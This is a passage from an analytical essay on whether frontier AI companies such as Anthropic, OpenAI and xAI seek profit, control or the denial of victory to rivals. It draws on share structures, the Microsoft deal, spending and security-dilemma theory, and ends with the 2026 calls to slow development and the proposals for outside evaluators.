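A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. In Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds another share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The public gets ordinary shares with one vote each.

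Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders lose the 50.1% once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, which won't reduce the 50.1%.

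Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. A founder who kept the pledge would give away $16 billion and have $4 billion left. The seven founders' combined stake would fall from about 9% of the company to less than 2%, but they would still hold the same majority of the vote.

That could not happen under the more usual arrangement, which separates control from money less completely than Class F does. Founders usually own shares with ten votes each and lose the extra votes when they part with them. With such shares, a 9.3% stake would carry about 51% of the votes, but only about 16% after the founders had given away four fifths of it.

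Someone who wanted only profit would not give away 80% of a fortune, but someone with a power motive might, since the last $16 billion adds little to what a controlling vote can do. A founder with a denial motive would also want the vote, to stop a rival or a careless investor from taking over the company. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites two people familiar with the plan who said it was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. A founder with any of these motives would want that insulation, as would one who just dislikes being told what to do.

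A further difficulty is that the founders don't seem to have given up much money for their control. Investors are used to such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41% of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, including 15 of 31 technology companies. Since 1980, technology companies that listed this way have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Anthropic's buyers weren't put off either, and paid $83 a share a day after Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated $70 to $78. The founders kept the votes and pledged the money, but they didn't have to choose between control and money.

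If the founders keep the pledge, it is still good evidence that they don't value money as an ordinary investor would. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and took a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for matching donations. Both decisions are good evidence of the same attitude, though generosity on that scale may also help it hire idealists. The shares in the fund carry no votes, so Anthropic again gave up money but not control.

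The trust is evidence against the power motive, because someone who wanted to control AGI would be unlikely to let outsiders choose most of the board. The four current trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and none of them is obviously under the founders' control. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them, and he expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until enough of them leave. On that reading, the trust still restrains the founders, who would have to win over a large staff to overrule it, but less than its power to choose most of the board suggests.

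### Founders who wanted control without AGI

Founders kept control of technology companies long before anyone raced to build AGI. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin took Google public in 2004, they kept shares with ten votes each and told investors they wanted to protect the company from short-term pressure and takeovers. They pointed to newspaper companies, such as the owner of the New York Times, which had done the same to protect their journalism. Mark Zuckerberg had about 57% of the votes when Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012.

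Zuckerberg also refused to sell, turning down about $1 billion from Yahoo in 2006. Six years later the stock market valued Facebook at about $100 billion, so keeping the company was also profitable. Someone using only the sale test might still have suspected him of wanting power.

The closest precedent for Anthropic's arrangement also comes from Facebook. In 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their shares. The next year Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, a few days before the trial. If Zuckerberg could want to give up wealth but not control at a company that sold advertisements, Anthropic's founders could want the same without expecting a decisive advantage.

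Elon Musk has explained why he wants more shareholder votes at Tesla, his car company. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. On a call with investors in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could throw him out after he had built an enormous "robot army". He said he wanted a "strong influence" over it, but not so many votes that nobody could fire him if he went mad. Two weeks later the shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion in stock, which could give him roughly the 25% he had asked for.

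Musk was worried about who would command the robots, whereas an ordinary founder worries about losing the company. His worry nearly fits the definition of a power motive, or of a denial motive if he mainly feared whoever would replace him. In 2024 he gave a denial motive, saying that a smaller stake would make it too easy for "dubious interests" to take over Tesla.

Musk was asking for votes in the form of shares that might be worth a trillion dollars, so someone who wanted only the money could have said the same things. But in 2024 he also wrote that he would be fine with a second class of stock that carried extra votes, and that he had been told a company already on the stock market couldn't create one. Such stock would have given him the votes without making him any richer. His statement suggests that he wanted control, though only weakly, since he had been told the option wasn't available.

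Musk also provided the closest thing to a real sale test in February 2025, when he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously refused, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale. A board with a denial motive would have refused Musk, and so would one that wanted power. But a board interested only in money also had good reason to refuse, because investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion four months earlier and were preparing to value it at much more. Distinguishing these motives would have required a far higher offer from a trustworthy buyer.

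### Why losing money fits every motive

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Losses that large do not by themselves show that a company is after something other than profit.

Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. In the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss mainly to the donation matching and to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing power bought on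 long-term contracts. Without the donation matching, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

So two companies with similar beliefs about AGI have very different accounts, which is already a reason not to read motives from losses. A simple bet explains why a profit-seeker might lose as much as OpenAI does. Suppose a company expects to lose $45 billion a year for four years, or $180 billion in all, in return for a one-in-ten chance of building a business worth $2 trillion. The chance is worth $200 billion, so the bet is a good one even for an investor with no interest in who controls AGI. A leader who wanted control would place the same bet, and so would one who was afraid of a rival. (The chance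 and the size of the prize are invented.)

Most of the money OpenAI loses belongs to investors, so how much it can lose depends on what they expect to get back. Very few of them can hope to control AGI by owning a fraction of a percent of one company. If Altman wanted to spend far more than the commercial prospects justified, he would have to find investors who misjudged those prospects or shared his aims. OpenAI had difficulty completing its latest funding round, which suggests that investors do limit its spending.

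Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power came to about $895 billion in early November and have risen slightly since. Rijo describes them as stretching over about two decades, so they average about $45 billion a year, a little over half of Anthropic's yearly sales at October's rate. The payments probably won't be even, and a few bad years could ruin the company. But a firm might still make commitments of this size because its customers need more computing power than it has.

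The leaders' comments on the spending are not much better evidence of whether they seek power or profit. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He gave a commercial reason, which was that Google could find other uses for its data centres if demand for AI disappointed. Zuckerberg went further in September 2025, saying that it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but worse to be out of position when superintelligence arrived. That sounds like premise 1, though he described the loss as one of new products and the value they would create.

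In his statement of principles for OpenAI, Altman admits that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and he attributes the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. Providing cheap AI to everyone requires many data centres. It would also bring in many customers, so both the mission and the business plan require buying the compute.

The most revealing of these statements came from Amodei, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if he bought enough computers for $1 trillion of annual revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He therefore meant to buy less than his own forecasts of AI progress might justify. A leader who was certain that second place meant permanent subjection would accept a much larger risk of bankruptcy, because he would have little to lose. Amodei evidently thinks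 that Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and survive. The $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power is probably part of the cost of his caution.

### The plan to automate research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement "closing the loop". The company has not reached this point and does not think it is inevitable, but its engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI.

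Mowshowitz takes closing the loop to be Anthropic's core business plan. He finds a claim in its prospectus that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals, which is close to what someone who believed in a decisive advantage would expect. But the wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money. An accounting software company would also warn that it could lose customers if its competitors improved their products faster.

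Critics have described the plan as a pursuit of both power and profit. Steven Pinker, several Nobel laureates and others signed a statement against Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance", as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and also signed, accused the AI companies of endangering everyone "to enrich themselves". He objected that Anthropic had boasted to prospective investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage. Dominance and enrichment are different aims, but Tegmark had little reason to separate them, because if he is right about the danger, it is the same whichever aim Anthropic has.

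A company has reason to automate research whether it seeks profit, seeks power or fears a rival. Automation makes products better and cheaper, it could lengthen a lead, and a fearful company would want to do it before a rival does. The speed at which a company automates research therefore doesn't show its motive on its own.

How much control a company keeps over AI development might tell us a little more about its aims. Anthropic told investors that it does not intend to let its Claude model design frontier models entirely by itself, without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. A power-seeker has a selfish reason to keep such a promise, because winning is no use to it if it then loses control of its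 AI. A profit-seeker would be tempted to break the promise if a less careful rival began taking its customers. A company that mainly wants to deny victory to a rival would also be tempted if it thought that rival was about to win. Nobody can test these predictions until keeping the promise puts the company at a disadvantage.

### What OpenAI sold to Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once allowed Microsoft to use and sell the models that OpenAI built before AGI, but gave it no rights to AGI itself. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

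Any motive could have led OpenAI to want that exclusion, because it kept AGI from a powerful company and reserved for OpenAI the most valuable product it would ever make. The terms became even more commercial after 2019. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as AI capable of generating about $100 billion in profit for the early investors.

In October 2025 OpenAI gave up most of the exclusion. Under a new agreement, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. If OpenAI claims to have reached AGI, an independent panel, instead of the board, has to confirm it. In exchange, OpenAI got more freedom to buy computing power from other providers and Microsoft's consent to its new structure, in which investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Some of OpenAI's promised funding depended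 on that restructuring.

This choice does distinguish between the motives. OpenAI traded the exclusion for money and room to grow, even though it had said it was aiming for AI that could do research on its own by March 2028, well within the period the trade covered. A company whose first concern was sole control of AGI would have given up almost anything else to keep the exclusion, especially if it expected AGI within three years.

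Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for internal use, last only until the panel confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. If OpenAI ever gained a decisive advantage, it might well do so with an internal model that it never sold. Someone seeking power could therefore have agreed to these terms if they expected the decisive model to stay inside the company. But they would be taking a large risk, since Microsoft would still have a legal right to the products made from that model.

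In April 2026 the companies also cut the link between AGI and the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Reaching AGI would once have ended the partnership in its existing form. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far the technology has advanced.

The removal of the cap on investors' returns is harder to interpret, though it also looks like a victory for profit. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap, received about a quarter of the shares, and kept the right to appoint the company's board. If it had made this deal freely, it would have been choosing control over money, as either a power-seeker or a body that took its mission seriously would. But OpenAI's managers had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and changed course after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The outcome is therefore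 at least as much evidence of what the attorneys general wanted as of what OpenAI wanted.

Anthropic made the opposite choice in one important contract, refusing to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by saying he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute may seriously harm its reputation and put off other customers.

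Anthropic lost a very large customer because it kept a say over what people did with its AI. This is good evidence that profit doesn't always decide what Anthropic does, but it does little to show that the company wants to rule anyone. Giving up money to influence what other people do meets the literal definition of a power motive, but a pacifist who refuses to sell rifles does the same, and we don't usually call that a bid for power.

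### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues. They announced that superintelligence would be their first product, and that selling nothing before it would leave their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025 investors had put about $3 billion into the company and valued it at $32 billion.

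A company that gives up all its revenue may still be seeking profit, even though it seems to be the clearest case of a company with another aim. Its investors presumably hope for a return. If superintelligence would be worth trillions of dollars, and chatbots would only distract the researchers, then having no products might be the most profitable plan. A drug company also sells nothing for years while it tests its first medicine.

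Sutskever's refusal to sell the company is a little more informative. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and he declined, writing that he and his colleagues wanted to see their work through. One of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta soon afterwards. The refusal fits Sutskever's earlier objections to Hassabis and Musk, since a sale would have put his work under a single powerful owner. He might also have thought Meta's price was too low.

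Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the plan to have no products could change, partly because superintelligence might take longer than expected and partly because he had come to see value in letting the world get used to powerful AI. If his company does start selling products, it will be hard to tell whether he changed his view of safety or the company was running low on money.

### The evidence for ordinary business

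Anthropic owes its success mostly to selling a useful tool to companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's early focus on business customers for its lead over OpenAI. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

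Anthropic also competes on price. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests that rivals' price cuts may have been responsible. One expects such discounting from firms in a crowded market, not from a firm close to ruling the others.

A company seeking power would also need customers, but if it valued its lead above all else, it would sell them weaker models or refuse to serve potential rivals. Anthropic's best public models are excellent at programming, and anyone can buy access to them, including people trying to catch up with Anthropic. Each sale to these competitors earns money but slightly reduces Anthropic's lead. Anthropic does keep stronger models to itself, but it also has good commercial and safety reasons to finish testing a model before selling it.

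Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), beating the record that Musk's SpaceX had set in June. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027. Public shareholders expect quarterly results and can sue.

Karpf takes Amodei's failure to delay the sale as a sign that commercial ambition outweighs his fears. Karpf also notes that Amodei's proposals for regulation would all suit Anthropic, for instance by requiring its competitors to adopt testing that it already does. He expects Amodei to revise them as soon as they get in the company's way. Karpf's conclusion is about safety, but the argument applies equally to power. If Amodei puts the business ahead of his fears whenever the two conflict, premise 3 is false for Anthropic.

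The usual reply is that a company needs revenue to stay in the race. Based on the figures Anthropic (2026) announced, existing owners sold only 2.4% of the shares on offer. The company received the remaining $79 billion, before fees, which is nearly a year's sales at October's rate. A leader who wanted to control AGI, keep it from Altman and Musk, or make it safe would have wanted that money badly. On this view, Amodei needed to take the company public because of his fears.

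The reply is correct but incomplete, and it greatly weakens Karpf's argument about the sale of shares. It would excuse every commercial decision Anthropic could make, since any profit can pay for more computers. Someone who relies on it should be able to name something profitable that Anthropic would refuse to do. The dispute with the government is one example. Amodei's request in June for a government veto over new models is another, although he has lost nothing by it so far.

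Safe Superintelligence is a partial exception to the claim that staying in the race requires revenue. Sutskever told Patel that a company without products can use all its computers for research, while its larger rivals must use many of theirs to serve customers. He may be right about research, but the company's $3 billion is less than Anthropic spent on short-term computing power in one quarter. If progress depends mainly on scale, he will need either customers or investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

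### Which choices separate the motives

AI companies' losses, computer orders, price cuts, sales to businesses and public offerings don't show whether their leaders want money, want control or fear a rival. Leaders with any of these motives would make the same choices, provided they also wanted their companies to survive. The same is true of automating research, although it is the most alarming of these choices.

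The evidence against a pure profit motive is strongest at Anthropic. Its founders have pledged most of their wealth, it has set aside about $70 billion in shares for public benefit, and it lost the federal government as a customer over how its AI could be used. But a sincere mission explains those choices at least as well as a desire for power does, and Zuckerberg's 2016 plan shows that a founder can want to keep voting control while giving away the money, even at a company that has nothing to do with AGI. Musk's remarks about the robot army suggest a desire for control more directly, although they concern a company that is not a frontier developer.

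OpenAI's deal with Microsoft is evidence for the opposite view. When OpenAI had to choose between keeping control of AGI and getting the money to keep growing, it sold a large part of that control. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful as a claim about the whole industry. It is more plausible for a few founders who have made sure that nobody can outvote them, because they could put control before profit if the two conflicted, though so far they have seldom had to choose.

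## How the belief creates a security dilemma between companies

Premise 4 is that companies that want control, or fear that a rival will gain it, threaten one another much as rival states do. States can threaten each other even when none of them wants conquest. The political scientist John Herz gave this problem its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority over them worry that the others may attack or dominate them. They acquire power to protect themselves, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

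### Why states that want peace still arm

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but each will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay at theirs. Jervis applies this to states, with disarmament as the stag and a stock of weapons as the rabbit.

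States have a further reason to doubt each other's intentions, because leaders who are content today can't guarantee that they or their successors will stay that way. Company leaders can't guarantee it either. When Sam Altman was removed as OpenAI's CEO in 2023, a rival who trusted him would have had to deal with someone else for the few days before he returned.

Jervis contrasts the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by arming even if the other disarms. If AI companies are in a stag hunt, an agreement to slow down requires only good evidence that rivals have slowed down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also requires a penalty for cheating, because each company would be tempted to cheat even if it knew its rivals were complying.

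Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, which means holding back while the other side doesn't. His example is the American debate over whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The two sides disagreed about whether to race because they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents thought the United States could fall behind the Soviet Union for a while and still be safe, while advocates thought that letting the Russians have the bomb first would make catastrophe "all but certain".

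An AI company that expects an ordinary market can think like the opponents of the bomb. It can survive in second place, so it can wait to see what its rival does before responding. OpenAI, for example, has lost first place in sales and still does plenty of business. A company that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage can't safely wait. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and they may feel more vulnerable than they are.

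The security dilemma should affect some companies more than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours, claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs, and wanted the great powers to regulate most disputes. Google is a little like Britain, since it would still have advertising revenue if its AI fell behind. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so one would expect them to be more suspicious and to ask for tighter rules. Both have asked for rules, but so has Hassabis at Google.

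### Attack, defence and the training of a model

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether an observer can tell the two apart. These two variables combine to give four situations.

| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states must arm early and look like aggressors | Peaceful states can show what they are, but an aggressor is a serious danger |
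| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm one another, but all of them can be safe at once | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

For an AI company, an attack would be anything that brought its rivals under its control, and a defence would be anything that kept it out of theirs. Defence works fairly well at present, because followers can copy the leader's work and hire its staff, so leads last for months. But someone who expects a decisive advantage thinks that followers will be unable to catch up once a company crosses some threshold. For a company that believes this, the surest protection against a rival that might cross the threshold is to cross it first, which puts the rival in the position the company was trying to avoid.

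The belief also makes attack and defence harder to tell apart. Jervis points out that the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open also threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Anthropic's position is similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he and his co-founders wanted to set an example of safety that other companies would feel pressure to copy. He says the example works better if Anthropic is leading, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that the aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. OpenAI can see that Anthropic has bought more computers and trained a stronger model, but it can't see why.

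Even research on making AI obedient is ambiguous. An obedient superintelligence would be less likely to escape human control, which is good for everyone, but it would also be more useful to an owner who wanted to give it orders everyone else would hate.

Some precautions alarm nobody. Jervis mentions putting bars on one's windows, and an AI company can guard its models against theft. It can also buy a share of a rival. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, so Google would make money if Anthropic won. Jervis discusses a similar guarantee, a proposed scheme to pay white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He thought it would encourage them to stay, because nobody would need to rush to leave before the others. Google's shares carried no votes, however, so they would compensate it for losing the market without giving it a say over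 AGI. They would therefore do little for someone with a denial motive.

The companies also trade with each other in ways that states would avoid if they feared conquest by each other. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for data-centre capacity owned by Musk, whose company also trains frontier models. Musk may think that Anthropic would find the computers elsewhere, or he may need the money. But if he were truly afraid of Anthropic's victory, he would probably be more reluctant to rent to it, so this is evidence against premise 4, at least for these two companies.

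### Why the leader can't promise restraint

A company's fear of its rival would matter less if the rival could credibly promise not to abuse its victory. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why such promises fail. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some division of whatever is in dispute that both prefer to fighting. But a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect that division later.

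Suppose two rivals divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them expects to grow weaker. If that side fights now, it wins 60% of the prize in both periods but loses 0.1 in the fighting, for a total of 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, it will be so weak in the second period that it gets only 5%. Its rival can offer at most all of today's prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. The weakening side therefore fights, even when its rival concedes everything it can.

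Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. If fighting also takes 0.1 from the rising side, that side gets 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. If it instead gave up all of today's prize and 20% of tomorrow's, it would get 0.8 and the weakening side would get 1.2, each 0.1 more than from fighting. But the weakening side knows today that when tomorrow comes, nobody can stop the rising side from keeping 95%.

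With these numbers, peace is impossible whenever the weakening side expects less than 10% in the second period, because even all of today's prize would not be enough to match the value of fighting. If it expected 40%, then 70% of today's prize would be enough. The problem therefore arises only if power shifts by a lot and quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have traded places without such a shift, because each could expect to recover. If AI research extended a lead from three months to three years, that would be a large and fast enough shift to create the problem.

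Sutskever and Brockman used much the same argument against Musk in 2017, when they told him that their power to leave would fade as AGI came closer. Companies have a remedy that rising states lack, because courts can enforce their bargains. A leading company could sell its rival a fifth of its shares or contract to share what it builds, and a court would enforce the deal as long as the court was stronger than the company.

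The example also assumes that a fight today settles who gets what tomorrow. If fighting won 60% of today's prize but still left only 5% of tomorrow's, it would be worth 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the weakening side would be much better off accepting the peace it was offered. So this problem arises between companies only if they have some way of fighting that does lasting damage.

### What fighting means for a company

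Companies can weaken a rival without force by hiring away its staff, outspending it, suing it, or lobbying for laws that hold it back. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He added that DeepMind had been cornering people at a conference. OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 a year each. Altman's information was second-hand, but it frightened him enough that OpenAI added $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

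Announced spending can be partly a bluff. A few weeks earlier, Musk had told Brockman to announce much more than $100 million in funding, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to provide whatever other donors didn't. In the end he gave $38 million.

Musk's lawsuit comes closest to an attempt to cripple a rival, since he sought enormous damages and Altman's removal, and by then he owned a competing company. Lobbying may do more lasting damage, because a law still binds a rival after the dispute ends. Berkowitz reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked the American government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban would hold back careful Chinese developers as well as careless ones.

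None of these methods has yet eliminated a frontier developer. OpenAI kept its staff in 2015, Musk's suit failed, and Chinese companies remain only months behind. A company that wanted to fight its rival now would therefore be unwise to count on permanently winning 60% of everything. Its most promising option is to build AGI first, so a security dilemma between AI companies should mainly make them rush development.

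### Companies founded on distrust

The history of the frontier developers resembles Herz's circle. Altman wrote in May 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, and OpenAI launched that December. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI in 2023. The founders of each company expected to make AI safer, and each new company gave the older ones another competitor to worry about.

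They could justify adding a competitor because they assumed that somebody would build AI anyway. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Building looked much more sensible as a result. In his email, Altman did consider the possibility that nobody would build AI, but he dismissed it in one line.

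Brockman gave another justification in 2016, writing that many AI systems of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This is a reasonable argument for more competitors as long as they stay roughly equal. But if the first company to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, an extra competitor can't check the winner and only makes everyone else hurry.

People also start companies because they dislike their boss. In 1957 eight engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor company, largely because they couldn't bear how he ran it, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of the eight left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. None of them thought the maker of the best transistor would rule the world. One would therefore expect a chain of angry departures in a new industry with ambitious people and plenty of investors.

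Distrust best explains OpenAI's founding, because Altman named Google in the email that proposed it. Money doesn't explain very well why people joined. By Brockman's account, Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, when OpenAI was paying $275,000 and some stock. There was also ordinary ambition, since Brockman wanted to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company, and told Musk this was also the best way to become a leading research institution.

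The evidence for Anthropic is more mixed. Amodei describes its founding as an attempt to reduce the risk from the whole industry's AI, but the Wall Street Journal's account of fights over power and credit at OpenAI closely resembles the story of Fairchild. The case for xAI is weaker still. ChatGPT had shown in 2022 how large the market might be, and Mistral and Moonshot also started in 2023, without Musk's grudge against OpenAI. Musk did say that he wanted an alternative to Google and OpenAI. But in March 2023 he registered xAI and, about two weeks later, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, which gave his rivals some reason not to take his advice.

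### What would reassure a rival

A promise reassures a rival only if a company with bad intentions would be unwilling to make it. Words alone fail this test because they are free. Stopping work might pass it. Suppose a pause costs any company $1 billion in lost sales, and that being believed is worth $3 billion, because the rival then slows down too. A company that only wants safety gains $2 billion by pausing. An ambitious company also gives up some of its lead, which it values at $5 billion, so it would lose $3 billion and doesn't pause. The rival can tell them apart. (The figures are invented.)

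A peaceful company may also care a lot about its lead if it fears what its rival would do with one. Suppose it considers the ground it would lose by pausing to be worth $4 billion. Pausing would then cost it $5 billion in total and gain it $3 billion, so it doesn't pause, and it looks just like the ambitious company. The more decisive a company expects the winner's advantage to be, the more dangerous it finds the actions that would best show its good intentions.

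A reassuring gesture also has to last. OpenAI at first reassured people by promising to publish its research. In January 2016 someone emailed Musk that this might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Anyone reassured by OpenAI's openness would have been relying on a policy its founders already planned to drop.

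American competition law makes reassurance harder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even where this would clearly do good. An analysis in Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are then told of the failure and stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, because the law mainly targets agreements. Firmer commitments between companies would give rivals more assurance, but they also carry more legal risk.

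### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but didn't say when anyone should use them. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and thought competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. But an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer to anything, so the letter gave rivals no commitment to check.

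OpenAI's next signals conflicted. On 6 September its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. The same day OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and three days earlier it had released its most powerful public model. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, also report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Leaving a job at Anthropic means giving up a lot of money, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. But OpenAI could only have taken his resignation as evidence that Anthropic was in a hurry.

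#### Letting outsiders in

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published a plan that began with the problem of proof. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the steps are:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
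3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thought some of the coordination in the second step would need government support because it is legally difficult.

If the same group of these evaluators worked inside both companies, it could tell each whether the other was keeping its word, without passing on research secrets. Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also wonders who would pay the evaluators, since he sees Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fraction of that would be tempted to apply for a job at the company they were checking. He thinks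 a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but METR's assessment of the company that autumn shows that outsiders can confirm that a company follows its safety rules while a rival still doesn't know how far ahead the company is. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the evidence could speed up other developers, a legitimate worry that applies to nearly everything a rival would want to see.

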